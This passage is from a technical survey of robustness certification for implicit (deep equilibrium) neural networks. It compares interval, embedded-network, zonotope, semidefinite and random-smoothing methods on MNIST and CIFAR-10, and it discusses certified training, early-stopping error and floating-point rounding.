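This is a poor test of plain intervals, because nothing in the training made the network satisfy ρ(|W|) < 1, and the constraint it did satisfy, μ(W) ≤ 0, tends to make networks violate that condition. When the units are rescaled so that all entries of η are equal, μ(W) ≤ 0 requires each unit's self-inhibition to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute weights from the other 99 units. If those absolute weights average just over 0.01, the self-weight is below −1. The spectral radius of |W| is at least as large as any of its diagonal entries, so one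 such unit makes ρ(|W|) greater than 1.

There are two more reasons to doubt the result for plain intervals. Jafarpour and colleagues tested them only by comparing output boxes, although direct margin bounds also work with plain intervals. And if the MNIST test used the same code as the two-neuron example, it may contain the same error and should be repeated. It is fair to conclude only that plain intervals are unsuitable for a network trained without regard to their condition. Networks that Wei and Kolter trained to satisfy such a condition gave much better results.

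The embedded bounds also left a large gap between the number of images certified as robust and the number for which attacks failed to cause a misclassification. Jafarpour and colleagues attacked the network with projected gradient descent and with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the full radius in a single step. The gap was especially large at larger radii. Some of it may be due to the attacks missing misclassified inputs, but the experiment cannot separate this from looseness in the bounds.

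### Zonotopes against semidefinite programming

Müller and colleagues ran the most direct test of the two more computationally intensive approaches. They compared Craft, their zonotope verifier, with the robustness model of Chen and colleagues, which solves one semidefinite program for each wrong class. They used two monotone MNIST networks, one with 87 hidden units that Chen and colleagues had tested and one with 40. Each network classified 99 of the first 100 test images correctly, and the times are averages over those 99.

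| Hidden units | Radius per pixel | Attack failed | Certified by semidefinite program | Certified by Craft | Seconds, semidefinite program | Seconds, Craft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 401.5 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 95 | 88 | 94 | 357.7 | 8.82 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 | 196.4 | 17.19 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 29 | 5 | 8 | 121.0 | 21.25 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 63.0 | 12.88 |
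| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388.1 | 1.40 |
| 87 | 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 98 | 1,186.8 | 2.66 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 599.9 | 15.75 |
| 87 | 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 5 | 387.6 | 14.53 |
| 87 | 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 214.5 | 9.75 |

Craft certified at least as many images as the other method in every row. The difference was clearest on the smaller network at radius 0.05, where Craft certified twice as many. On the larger network at the same radius, it certified 30 images instead of 24, which is the 25% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. At radius 0.01, both methods certified nearly every image that survived the attack, so there was almost no room for improvement.

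Craft's speed advantage depends on the radius. At 0.01, Craft was 414 times as fast on the smaller network and 992 times as fast on the larger one. The larger figure is just under three orders of magnitude, although Müller and colleagues describe the speedup as three to four. At 0.07 and above, Craft was 5 to 27 times as fast. Hardware may account for some of the difference, because Craft ran on a graphics processor, whereas Chen and colleagues used a laptop.

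The semidefinite method gets faster as the radius grows, probably because a run can stop at the first wrong class it fails to rule out. The times on the larger network fit this explanation. At a radius of 0.01, nearly every image needs all nine programs, so one program takes about 154 seconds. At 0.10, where the method certifies nothing, the average of 214 seconds per image corresponds to about 1.4 programs.

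Chen and colleagues had earlier certified 99 images at radius 0.01, one more than in the new test. At radius 0.05, their attack failed on 82 images, while that of Müller and colleagues failed on only 75. Seven of the images that seemed to be missing a certificate therefore could never have had one. Craft still leaves 45 images undecided at that radius.

Zonotopes may not be tighter than semidefinite relaxations in general. Chen and colleagues used the simplest semidefinite relaxation, without the extra constraints that bounds on the hidden units would supply, whereas Craft adjusts its ReLU approximation for each image that is close to being certified. A semidefinite program that starts from Craft's bounds might certify more images than either method alone, though it would still be slow.

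### Larger networks

Craft has also handled much larger networks than the semidefinite method. Müller and colleagues tested it on fully connected networks with up to 200 hidden units and on two convolutional networks, in which each unit connects only to units near it in the image. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.05, it certified 26 of the 80 images that survived the attack for a fully connected network with 200 units, and 68 of 80 for a convolutional network with 648. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, it certified 22 of 36 such images for a fully connected network with 200 units, and 29 of 32 for a convolutional network with 800. Certification for this convolutional network took 41 seconds per image.

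A larger network isn't necessarily harder to certify. Müller and colleagues found the convolutional results surprising. These results may occur because a unit with fewer incoming connections collects fewer error terms at each step, but they did not test this explanation.

They describe 87 hidden units as the most the semidefinite solver can handle on MNIST, but that is only the largest network tested. It is well below the size limit that Chen and colleagues give for the solver, so the time needed to solve each program is the tighter constraint.

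### What each method costs

The next table compares all five methods for a network with n hidden units, p inputs and ten classes. The second column gives the number of multiplications, without constant factors for the last two methods. The last column covers only the tests in this section.

| Approach | Cost per iteration | Number of solves | Largest network tested (hidden units) |
|---|---|---|---|
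| Sensitivity bounds | n² | One constant per network, then one ordinary solution per image | 100 |
| Plain interval equations | 2n² | One solution of twice the size per image | 100 |
| Embedded network | 2n² | One solution of twice the size per image | 100 |
| Zonotopes (Craft) | n²k, with k error terms | One sequence of sets per image, often with hundreds of steps | 800 |
| Semidefinite programming (robustness model) | at least (1 + p + n)³ | Nine programs per image | 87 |

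For sensitivity bounds, the time needed to find the constant depends on the formula. Row sums and singular values take almost no time to compute, while the condition of Revay and colleagues requires solving a semidefinite program. But the size of that program depends on n, not on the number of pixels.

The number of inputs affects the running time of the zonotope and semidefinite methods much more than that of the interval methods, which use the inputs only once per image to compute their contribution to each unit. A zonotope carries an error term for every pixel through every step, and the semidefinite program has a row for every pixel. By rough count, with 87 hidden units and 784 pixels, one embedded step of an interval method takes 15,000 multiplications, one zonotope step takes several million, and one iteration of the semidefinite solver takes at least 660 million. This is why the running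 times differ so much more than the sizes of the networks.

Running time also depends on the number of steps, which for the embedded network can grow with the strength of self-inhibition. For a network with a self-weight of −9 and μ(W) = 0, each step is guaranteed to multiply the error by at most 0.9, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 can take up to 66 steps. Even then, the whole calculation takes less work than a single zonotope step on a network of that size.

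### Which methods share a test

The published tests form two separate groups. On the MNIST network with 100 hidden units, Jafarpour and colleagues compared infinity-norm sensitivity bounds, plain intervals and the embedded network. On the monotone network with 87 hidden units, Chen and colleagues compared Euclidean sensitivity bounds with semidefinite programming, and Müller and colleagues added zonotopes. The box-only version of Craft does not test the plain or embedded equations, because it starts with Peaceman-Rachford steps, which are a different calculation.

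None of these experiments compares the embedded network with zonotopes or semidefinite programs. The embedded network takes about a millisecond and Craft takes one to 21 seconds, but these times come from different networks on different machines. The embedded network is almost certainly faster, but we can't tell from these times how many more images Craft would certify.

The two groups use networks trained under different conditions, which may look like an obstacle to a joint test. For ReLU networks it isn't one. Define the matrix K as in the two-neuron example, with 1 − wᵢᵢ on its diagonal and −|wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. The condition μ(W) < 1 for some η says that every entry of Kη is positive. A standard theorem about matrices of this type, called M-matrices, then supplies a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which ΛK + KᵀΛ is positive definite. For every non-zero vector v,

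vᵀΛ(I − W)v ≥ |v|ᵀΛK|v| > 0,

so W satisfies the monotone condition in the inner product weighted by Λ. Let S be the square root of Λ. Rescaling the hidden units by S replaces W by SWS⁻¹, which satisfies the ordinary monotone condition, and leaves every output of the network unchanged.

For example, the matrix [−8, 8; 0, 0] satisfies the measure condition but fails the monotone one. Doubling the scale of the second unit turns it into [−8, 4; 0, 0], which satisfies both. One could rescale the 100-unit MNIST network in the same way and run Craft on it. The semidefinite program would have 885 rows, only 13 more than the one Chen and colleagues solved.

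### A benchmark that would settle the ranking

A useful benchmark would start with ReLU networks that satisfy ρ(|W|) < 1, because all five approaches apply to them after rescaling. It would add networks that satisfy only μ(W) < 1, where plain intervals do not apply, and monotone networks that fail the measure condition for every η, where neither plain intervals nor the embedded network applies. Without all three groups, the choice of networks could determine in advance which method performs best, as it did for plain intervals on MNIST.

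Every method should bound the margins directly, over the same input boxes and on the same hardware. The benchmark should record the lower bound on each margin as well as whether it is positive, because a count of certified images would show little difference between methods at small radii, where they may all succeed, or at large radii, where they may all fail. On networks with perhaps ten or twenty hidden units, a mixed-integer program could compute the exact margins, letting us measure how loose each bound is without relying on an attack.

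The test also needs more than 100 images, since a difference of six is too small to rank two methods with confidence. At 1,388 seconds per image, the semidefinite method would take 160 days on the full MNIST test set but only 16 days on 1,000 images. The results should list which images each method certifies, because in practice one would run the embedded network first and use Craft or a semidefinite program only on the images it leaves undecided. The number of additional images these methods certify therefore matters more than their totals.

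## What it costs to train a network that can be certified

The tests so far measured how much each method could prove about already trained networks. Another approach is to train the network until a bound that is quick to compute is tight enough. In *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, Müller and colleagues (2021) argue for better bounds, because they expect monotone networks to be fairly robust already and found existing verifiers either imprecise or too slow for larger networks. Gowal and colleagues favor training, since a suitable loss and schedule let a feedforward network adapt until even interval bounds are tight.

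### Better bounds or a better network

A better bound could certify at most the share of images that survive an attack. The table compares four results on MNIST. The first two come from Jafarpour and colleagues and Davydov and colleagues, and the last two are for Craft, the zonotope verifier, on the first 100 test images.

| Network and method | Radius | Correct under attack | Certified | Most a better bound could add |
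|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, ordinary training, embedded bounds | 0.1 | 8.04% | 0% | 8.04 points |
| Implicit, trained on the embedded bounds | 0.1 | 85.84% | 83.13% | 2.71 points |
| Monotone with 87 units, ordinary training, Craft | 0.05 | 75% | 30% | 45 points |
| Monotone with 87 units, ordinary training, Craft | 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 0 |

At radius 0.1, a perfect verifier could certify at most 8.04% of the images for the ordinary network. Training on the bound raises the certified share to 83.13%. That share would be at least as high at radius 0.05, because a smaller input box never gives looser embedded bounds. Craft certifies 30% at that radius on its ordinary network. According to Davydov and colleagues, training on the bound lowers accuracy on unaltered images by a few percentage points.

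At radius 0.01, Craft certifies 99% without any special training, so there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of such training. Better bounds are also the only option for someone who must certify a network they cannot retrain.

The more precise methods are too slow to use during training. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 30 epochs (passes through the training set) require 1.8 million bounds. Craft averages 9.75 seconds per image at radius 0.1, so it would take about 200 days. The semidefinite method would take at least 12 years. Jafarpour and colleagues trained their network on the embedded bounds in about 16 minutes.

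### Putting the bound into the loss

Let mⱼ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is then

ℓ(m) = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. It falls as any of the margins mⱼ rises. If m̲ⱼ is a lower bound on mⱼ over the input box, ℓ(m̲) is therefore at least as large as the loss at every input in the box. Reducing it reduces the worst case. If ℓ(m̲) drops below log 2, the sum is below 1, so every m̲ⱼ is positive and the image is certified.

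Training with this loss favours weights that are easy to certify. In a small example, two units z₁ and z₂ both copy an input x in [1, 2], and a two-class classifier has the margin 3z₁ − 2z₂. This margin equals x, so it is never below 1, but interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 3·1 − 2·2 = −1 and a worst-case loss of 1.31. The margin z₁ + 0·z₂ is the same function of x, but its interval lower bound of 1 is exact, which reduces the worst-case loss to 0.31. The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, so training with it would not favour the second.

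Training on the worst-case loss alone can be unstable. Davydov and colleagues follow Gowal and colleagues in mixing the two losses:

(1 − κ)ℓ(m) + κℓ(m̲).

Their training ran for 40 epochs. The weight κ and the input radius were both zero for the first ten epochs. Over the next ten, κ rose linearly to 0.75 and the radius to 0.1, and both then stayed constant.

Training begins with a small radius so that the bounds stay close to the actual margins, which lets the network first learn to classify and then adapt as the box grows. If the bounds are too loose at the start, the worst-case loss can be well above log 10, or about 2.3, which is the loss of a ten-class network whose margins are zero because its output doesn't depend on its input. Training can then reduce the loss just by shrinking the weights until the network reaches that state.

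Training with the Lipschitz penalty of Jafarpour and colleagues takes less computation. The penalty adds λ times the infinity-norm bound L to the ordinary loss. Over an input box of radius ε, the cross-entropy rises by at most 2Lε, so the penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss if λ is at least 2ε. But they used values of λ as small as 10⁻⁵, which is enough only for radii up to 0.000005, about a thousandth of one grey level. For larger radii, a penalty this small encourages robustness but doesn't guarantee a bound on the worst-case loss.

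An epoch took 9.8 seconds with the Lipschitz penalty and 23.9 seconds on average with the embedded bounds. Larger λ increased certified robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy. Jafarpour and colleagues conclude that training on the embedded bounds makes networks both more accurate and more robust. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, because the networks with the Lipschitz penalty were trained for only 15 epochs.

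### How gradients pass through the bounds

Gradient descent requires the derivatives of the limits z̲ and z̄ with respect to each weight. The limits are the hidden state of the embedded network, so implicit differentiation applies to them too.

Stack the two limits into one vector v, which solves

v = σ(W̃v + h),  W̃ = [M, N; N, M],

where h contains the contributions of the input limits and the offsets. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ at the solution, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Differentiating the equation and rearranging gives a second, linear equation for a vector q of the same length:

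q = D(W̃ᵀq + g).

The gradient is q with respect to h and qᵢvⱼ with respect to entry (i, j) of W̃. Each weight of W appears in W̃ twice, once in an equation for a lower limit and once in one for an upper limit, so its gradient is the sum of two such products. The condition μ(W) < 1 guarantees that the linear equation has exactly one solution, and the damped iteration used for the limits finds it.

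In the one-neuron network z = ReLU(wz + u) with w = −2 and u in [1, 2], the lower limit of z is 1/(1 − w) = 1/3. To compute the gradient of this limit with respect to w, we use g = 1, so the linear equation is q = −2q + 1 and q = 1/3. Multiplying q by the limit gives 1/9, which is the derivative of 1/(1 − w) at w = −2.

Li and colleagues save time with the phantom gradient, which approximates this calculation. Compared with solving the linear equation iteratively, it raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. An inaccurate gradient may lead to worse weights, but it cannot invalidate a certificate, because the final bounds depend only on the trained weights.

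### Implicit against feedforward networks on MNIST

Davydov and colleagues used the same schedule to train five implicit networks on the embedded bounds and five feedforward networks on interval bounds. The implicit networks had 100 hidden units and 89,710 parameters. The feedforward networks had hidden layers of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 25 units and 93,200 parameters. At radius 0.1, the implicit networks averaged 83.13% certified accuracy, compared with 79.26% for the feedforward networks.

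The choice of test images adds little uncertainty, because with 10,000 images the standard error of each network's accuracy is only about 0.4 points. Variation between training runs matters more, and five runs of each kind give only a rough estimate of it. The difference of 3.87 points is significant at the 5% level if the standard deviation between runs is below about 2.6 points. Davydov and colleagues plot this standard deviation as a band around each curve but do not state its value.

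Even a significant difference would apply only to these two designs, and the feedforward design is at a disadvantage. Interval bounds loosen with every layer, and the feedforward network has five, which narrow to 25 units before the output. A feedforward network with two hidden layers of 100 units would have 89,610 parameters, almost exactly as many as the implicit network, and fewer layers to loosen the bounds. Without a comparison to such a network, the experiment can't separate the benefit of an implicit network from the benefit of avoiding depth.

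Mao, Balauca and Vechev warn in *CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training methods, that published comparisons often use different schedules and poorly tuned settings. Davydov and colleagues avoided differing schedules, but κ = 0.75 may suit one kind of network better than the other. Plotting certified accuracy against ordinary accuracy for many settings would be more informative. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) draws on multi-objective optimisation, which searches for the best trade-offs between two or more such goals.

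The accuracies under attack, 85.84% and 8.04%, may also be too high. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang et al., 2022) found that standard attacks can fail on equilibrium models because the gradients they use do not match the solver's forward computation. A stronger attack could lower both figures, which would leave even less room for a better bound to improve certified accuracy.

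### Larger images

Li and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the plain interval equations. Their model, CerDEQ, stacks three equilibrium layers for CIFAR-10 and has as many parameters as the seven-layer convolutional network in the comparison. During warm-up, two further penalties in the loss keep the bounds narrow and prevent units from switching off permanently. The table gives averages over five runs at radius 8/255, converted from error rates.

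| Network | Ordinary accuracy, 70 epochs | Certified accuracy, 70 epochs | Ordinary accuracy, 200 epochs | Certified accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 43.36% | 31.19% | 48.28% | 34.42% |
| Wide ResNet | 43.26% | 31.21% | 48.05% | 34.09% |
| ResNeXt | 40.67% | 29.38% | 46.32% | 33.09% |
| CerDEQ | 46.57% | 32.79% | 49.66% | 35.02% |

CerDEQ comes first in every column, but its lead in certified accuracy over the seven-layer network shrinks from 1.6 points after 70 epochs to 0.6 after 200. The reported spread between runs is about 0.25 points for each network, so even the smaller lead is probably real. Much of the early lead seems to come from faster learning per epoch.

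CerDEQ's epochs also take longer. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, its slowest epoch took 877 seconds, compared with 450 for Wide ResNet with comparable training. Given equal computing time, the feedforward network could train for almost twice as many epochs, which might erase CerDEQ's lead.

At a large radius, training for this kind of certificate reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and that loss is now a much larger problem than looseness in the bounds. Every network in the table misclassifies at least half of the unaltered images. For CerDEQ's best run, attacks failed on 37.9% of the images and the bounds certified 35.3%, so a perfect verifier would add at most 2.6 points.

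On Tiny ImageNet, CerDEQ certified 17.84% of the images at radius 1/255, against 17.64% for the seven-layer network. At radius 8/255 it certified 5.55% against 4.56%, a gain of one percentage point that Li and colleagues describe as an improvement of nearly 20%. They took the competing figures from another paper. A feedforward network built from a different kind of unit reached 5.78% at that radius.

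Wei and Kolter describe IBP-MonDEQ's certified robustness as "comparable", and Li and colleagues, whose model competes with it, also report a figure of 33.13% after 280 epochs. That is close to ResNeXt's result in the table and 1.3 points below that of the seven-layer network. The results on these datasets show that certified training works about as well for implicit networks as for feedforward ones, or at most slightly better.

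These 2022 results still appear to be the most recent for certified training of implicit networks on input boxes. The training guarantee in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (September 2026) is only that the network's predictions on a fixed set of examples will reach their targets to a chosen precision if several conditions hold. It does not cover changes to the inputs.

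### What the weight conditions cost

Each method needs W to satisfy a condition, and a narrower condition might exclude useful networks. In principle, the conditions barely limit what a network can compute. Every feedforward network satisfies ρ(|W|) < 1, so with enough units an implicit network under this condition can compute whatever a feedforward network can. Any loss must therefore come from needing more units or from worse training results.

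For ReLU networks, widening the condition from ρ(|W|) < 1 to μ(W) < 1 adds no expressive power. Removing the self-connections, as in the section on embedded networks, turns any network with μ(W) < 1 into an equivalent one of the same size with ρ(|W|) < 1. For ReLU networks, the condition for plain intervals is therefore no more limiting than the one Davydov and colleagues use, despite their objection that it restricts what a network can express. Their condition may still make good weights easier for gradient descent to find.

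Monotone networks do go further. Consider

z₁ = ReLU(2z₂ + v₁),  z₂ = ReLU(−2z₁ + v₂).

While the second unit is off, raising v₁ by 1 raises z₁ by 1. When both units are on, z₁ = (v₁ + 2v₂)/5, so this response falls to 1/5. In a two-unit ReLU network with μ(W) < 1, the first unit always keeps more than half of its response when the second switches on. The embedded method excludes feedback this strong, although suitable output weights can often produce the same change in the final output.

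Li and colleagues found a larger drawback in practice. After 70 epochs, simply rescaling the weights gave certified accuracies of 30.16% or 31.34%, depending on the kind of normalisation, compared with 32.79% for orthogonal weights. Ordinary accuracy was also about three to four points lower with rescaling. The better of the two rescaled versions had about the same certified accuracy as the feedforward networks, so CerDEQ's advantage depends on how it enforces the condition.

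Li and colleagues then imposed orthogonal weights on the seven-layer convolutional network, which does not need them. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 47.27% to 30.41%, and its certified accuracy fell from 33.25% to 28.34%. They conclude that orthogonal weights reduce the harm from strict constraints but do not remove it.

When input changes are measured by Euclidean length, Havens and colleagues avoid some of these drawbacks by starting from a network that is already good. They train a feedforward or monotone network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, rewrite it in the form of Revay and colleagues, and continue training. Their conversion preserves the guaranteed constant exactly, whereas an earlier conversion of monotone networks could increase it without limit and so weaken the certificates. For a monotone network whose output is the hidden state itself, their conversion requires only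 ‖U‖₂ ≤ m. They report that the method improves certified accuracy, but describe training equilibrium models with reasonable certified robustness as largely an open problem.

### Large models that satisfy none of the conditions

Large equilibrium models, such as the language models of Bai and colleagues, generally have none of these guarantees on W. The redesign by Sato and Iiduka makes a large image model converge, but it does not bound the model's outputs over a box of inputs. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* uses random smoothing, which places no conditions on the weights.

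Random smoothing replaces the classifier with a new one. To classify an image x, it adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that the network returns this class with probability at least p > 1/2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed prediction then stays the same for every change to x whose Euclidean length is below

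τΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With τ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32.

The formula comes from the least robust classifier among those that return the class with probability p. This classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary at distance τΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so the class keeps its majority until the change moves x across that boundary.

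The network's equation need not have a unique solution, because the proof treats the program as a black box and requires only that it return the same class whenever it receives the same noisy image. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and it is probabilistic because one can only estimate p from samples. It also gives no limits on the scores, so an engineer who needs to know that a control signal stays within an actuator's range cannot use it.

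For input boxes, the number of samples that random smoothing needs grows quickly. Li and colleagues note that the method takes a long time to sample and is hard to apply to changes bounded separately in each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the corners of a box with radius 8/255 are 1.74 from its centre. With τ = 0.5, certifying the whole box requires p to be about 0.99975. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence would take more than 27,000 noisy copies, all with the same predicted class.

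An equilibrium model has to solve its equation for each of these copies. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* uses a serialized form of random smoothing. Processing copies in series can save work because the solver can start each one from the previous copy's solution. But if the solver stops early or the equation has several solutions, the predicted class may depend on the earlier copies. The usual estimate of p assumes independent samples, so a serialized method has to correct for any dependence before issuing a certificate.

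## When a computed bound counts as a proof

Stopping a solver early is a problem for deterministic certificates too. Their soundness theorems hold for exact solutions and exact arithmetic, but a computer stops iterating before it reaches the solution and rounds almost every result. Either error can make the computed bound false.

The one-neuron network z = ReLU(−2z + u) with u in [1, 2] shows how. Its embedded equations have the exact limits 1/3 and 2/3 as their solution. Suppose we start the damped iteration at zero with a step size of 0.1. The upper limit then follows

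z̄ ← 0.9z̄ + 0.1 ReLU(−2z̄ + 2),

which equals 0.7z̄ + 0.2 as long as z̄ is below 1. After ten steps it has reached 0.648, but the network's output at u = 2 is 0.667. The lower limit, 0.324, is sound only because it happens to approach 1/3 from below.

This is consistent with the theorem of Jafarpour and colleagues. They prove by induction that the box after k steps encloses the original network's iterate after k steps. Only the limit of the boxes is guaranteed to enclose the solution.

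### Correcting for an early stop

Let G be one step of an iteration that shrinks distances by at least a factor q < 1, let v be the current pair of limits and v* the exact pair. By the triangle inequality,

‖v − v*‖ ≤ ‖v − G(v)‖ + ‖G(v) − G(v*)‖ ≤ ‖v − G(v)‖ + q‖v − v*‖,

and therefore

‖v − v*‖ ≤ ‖G(v) − v‖ / (1 − q).

The right-hand side contains only known numbers. In the example, the next step would change the upper limit by 0.0056 and the lower limit by half as much. The guaranteed factor for the embedded iteration is 0.9 at this step size, so the error is at most 0.0056/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.056. Widening both limits by this amount gives a sound interval of about [0.267, 0.704]. With several units and a weighted norm, the limits of unit i widen by ηᵢ times the error bound.

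A small change between steps is not enough by itself. With a step size of 0.001, the first step from zero moves the upper limit by only 0.002, although it is still 0.667 away from its target. The correction accounts for this because the factor also moves closer to 1. A damped step changes the limits by α times the residual, which is the difference between the two sides of the embedded equations. Since 1 − q is α(1 − μ₊), the step size cancels and the error bound is

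residual / (1 − μ₊).

Once a box is sound, the iteration can continue from it and stop at any step. The original network stays at its solution when started there, so by the same induction every later box contains that solution. Ten more steps from the corrected box need no further correction and give [0.331, 0.668].

### Testing a finished box

We can also ignore how a box arose and test the box itself. Take any limits z̲ ≤ z̄ and check that

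z̲ ≤ σ(Mz̲ + Nz̄ + U⁺x̲ + U⁻x̄ + b),
z̄ ≥ σ(Mz̄ + Nz̲ + U⁺x̄ + U⁻x̲ + b).

If both conditions hold in every coordinate, a damped embedded step with a permitted step size gives a box inside the current one. The damped step of the original network therefore maps the current box of states into itself for every input x in the input box. By Brouwer's theorem, the step has a fixed point in that box of states, which must be the network's solution for x because that solution is unique. The step size appears only in the proof, so the test needs only one evaluation of the embedded equations.

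For the one-neuron network, the conditions reduce to z̲ ≤ 1/3 and z̄ ≥ 2/3, so the test accepts exactly the sound boxes. It rejects the upper limit of 0.648 because the right-hand side is then larger, at 0.704. Testing the undamped layer would be much stricter, because even the exact box would fail.

A box that fails the test may pass after widening. If μ(W) < 1, the correction for an early stop always widens it enough. Widening the limits by tηᵢ raises the right-hand side for an upper limit by at most μ₊tηᵢ and lowers the right-hand side for a lower limit by at most the same amount, so the gap between the two sides closes once t reaches the residual divided by 1 − μ₊. A smaller widening is often enough. In the example, widening by 0.02 instead of 0.056 gives a box that passes, with an upper limit of 0.668. A program can start with a tiny widening and double it until the box passes.

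The test requires only a guarantee of a unique solution, not μ(W) or a contraction factor, so it also works for monotone networks. However, a monotone network that fails the measure condition may have no small box that passes the test. The containment theorem of Müller and colleagues serves the same purpose for zonotopes, so Craft has no stopping error to correct.

### Rounding

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an extreme example. In double precision with downward rounding, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0 instead of 1.

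The standard remedy is outward rounding. The computer rounds the result of every operation on a lower limit down and every operation on an upper limit up, so the computed interval always contains the exact one. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a feedforward verifier, GPUPoly, that rounds outward and also covers every order in which the deployed network might add its terms. These two measures double its memory use, more than double the number of operations, and prevent it from using standard matrix multiplication libraries.

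Many verifiers for feedforward networks do not round outward. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found cases in which two verifiers were unsound. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran several verifiers on nine small benchmark problems with their built-in attacks switched off. αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, declared two networks safe even though other tools found counterexamples for them. So did PyRAT when it ran on a GPU, where it cannot control rounding. PyRAT does round outward on a CPU, but there it solved only one of the nine problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding, though they did not rule out other software errors.

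No published bounding tool for implicit networks appears to have documented control of rounding error. Jafarpour and colleagues assume exact arithmetic in their theorem, and Müller and colleagues assume in their worked examples that the solver reaches the solution up to machine precision. Rounding probably affects few of the published certificates, because small errors matter only when a margin is barely positive, but a certificate is not a proof unless the rounding error is accounted for.

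For the embedded network, the self-mapping test allows a rigorous version that takes little extra computation. The iteration can run in ordinary arithmetic because it only produces a candidate box. Only the final test and the calculation of the output limits or margins need outward rounding. The condition on W also needs a rigorous check, but only once per network. For μ(W), this means adding up each row with upward rounding.

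If outward rounding is not available, one can add an explicit allowance for rounding error. In an MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the argument of each unit is a sum of 884 products and an offset. The rounding error is at most about 0.00005 times the sum of the absolute values of these terms in single precision, and about 10⁻¹³ times that sum in double precision. The double-precision allowance is negligible for almost any application.

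Zonotopes need more care because Craft does not separately test the steps it takes after the containment check. A rigorous version would have to control rounding errors from the successful check onwards, which it could do by adding them to the box part of the CH-Zonotope.

A semidefinite solver returns an identity whose coefficients match only approximately, and a matrix that may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. Both defects are repairable because the variables are bounded. For example, an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ can invalidate the bound by at most

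10⁻⁸ × (1 + ‖x‖² + ‖z‖²).

For MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the first two terms contribute less than 0.00001. Any box guaranteed to contain the hidden state bounds the third term.

Exact methods have the same problem, because mixed-integer solvers also use floating-point arithmetic. On a system of trigonometric equations, Tsao and Talbot found that one such solver, Gurobi, returned a solution about 10⁻¹⁴ outside the interval computed by a rigorous solver. An error that small rarely matters, but the solver does not guarantee that its errors are always so small.

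### What the deployed solver returns

A rigorous box for the exact solution may not contain the number a deployed network returns. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the full-precision model is the wrong target for verification, because the deployed model computes something slightly different. The difference comes from rounding in a feedforward network, but in an implicit network it also includes the solver's stopping error, which is usually much larger than the rounding error.

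Suppose the one-neuron network starts from zero, uses a step size of 0.1, and stops when its state changes by less than 1%, the tolerance Winston and Kolter used in training. For u = 1 it stops after 11 steps and returns 0.327, which is outside the exact output box, [1/3, 2/3]. The error is almost 2%, nearly twice the tolerance.

The error bound for an early stop applies here as well. Let ẑ be the state that the solver returns, and let

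ρ = maxᵢ |ẑ − σ(Wẑ + Ux + b)|ᵢ / ηᵢ

be its residual. Unit i is then at most ηᵢρ/(1 − μ₊) from its exact value, so output k is off by at most

(Σⱼ |cₖⱼ|ηⱼ) ρ / (1 − μ₊).

Widening the output box by this amount on each side makes it valid for the deployed network. If the solver returns a state only when ρ is at most 0.01, the box for the one-neuron network becomes [0.323, 0.677]. For a classifier, we compute the amount with the merged matrix TC instead of C and subtract it from each lower bound on a margin. If the solver runs out of steps before reaching the tolerance, it must report a failure, because the certificate does not cover its answer.

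For a monotone network, the uniqueness proof leads to a similar bound in the Euclidean norm,

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖₂/m) ‖ẑ − σ(Wẑ + Ux + b)‖.

Neither bound depends on how the solver found ẑ, which is an advantage over feedforward networks. *TAO* (2025) lists reasons the same network can give different results on different hardware, such as the order of additions and the way software combines operations. In an implicit network, such differences during the iteration do no harm if the final residual is small. Only the calculations of the residual and the output layer need an allowance for rounding. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, which states the residual bound for contractive layers, also requires this allowance in the residual.

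If a solver always takes the same number of steps, we can instead run the embedded iteration from the same starting point, with the same step size and number of steps. The induction proof shows that the result bounds what the solver returns, apart from rounding. The box [0.324, 0.648], which was unsound for the exact solution, is therefore the correct output range, to three digits, of a one-neuron network that always stops after ten steps.

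### Certified inference by continuation

Everything so far relies on the network having exactly one solution. Without that guarantee, a tiny residual may belong to the wrong solution. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, a single-author preprint from September 2026, addresses this case for individual inputs. Its method, continuation, starts at an input with a known solution and moves gradually along a path to the input of interest, correcting the state with a few steps of Newton's method after each move.

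Let s run from 0 to 1 along the path, and let H(s, z) = z − σ(Wz + Ux(s) + b). The method needs three numbers that hold near the solutions along the path:

- K, a bound on the norm of the inverse of the derivative of H with respect to z
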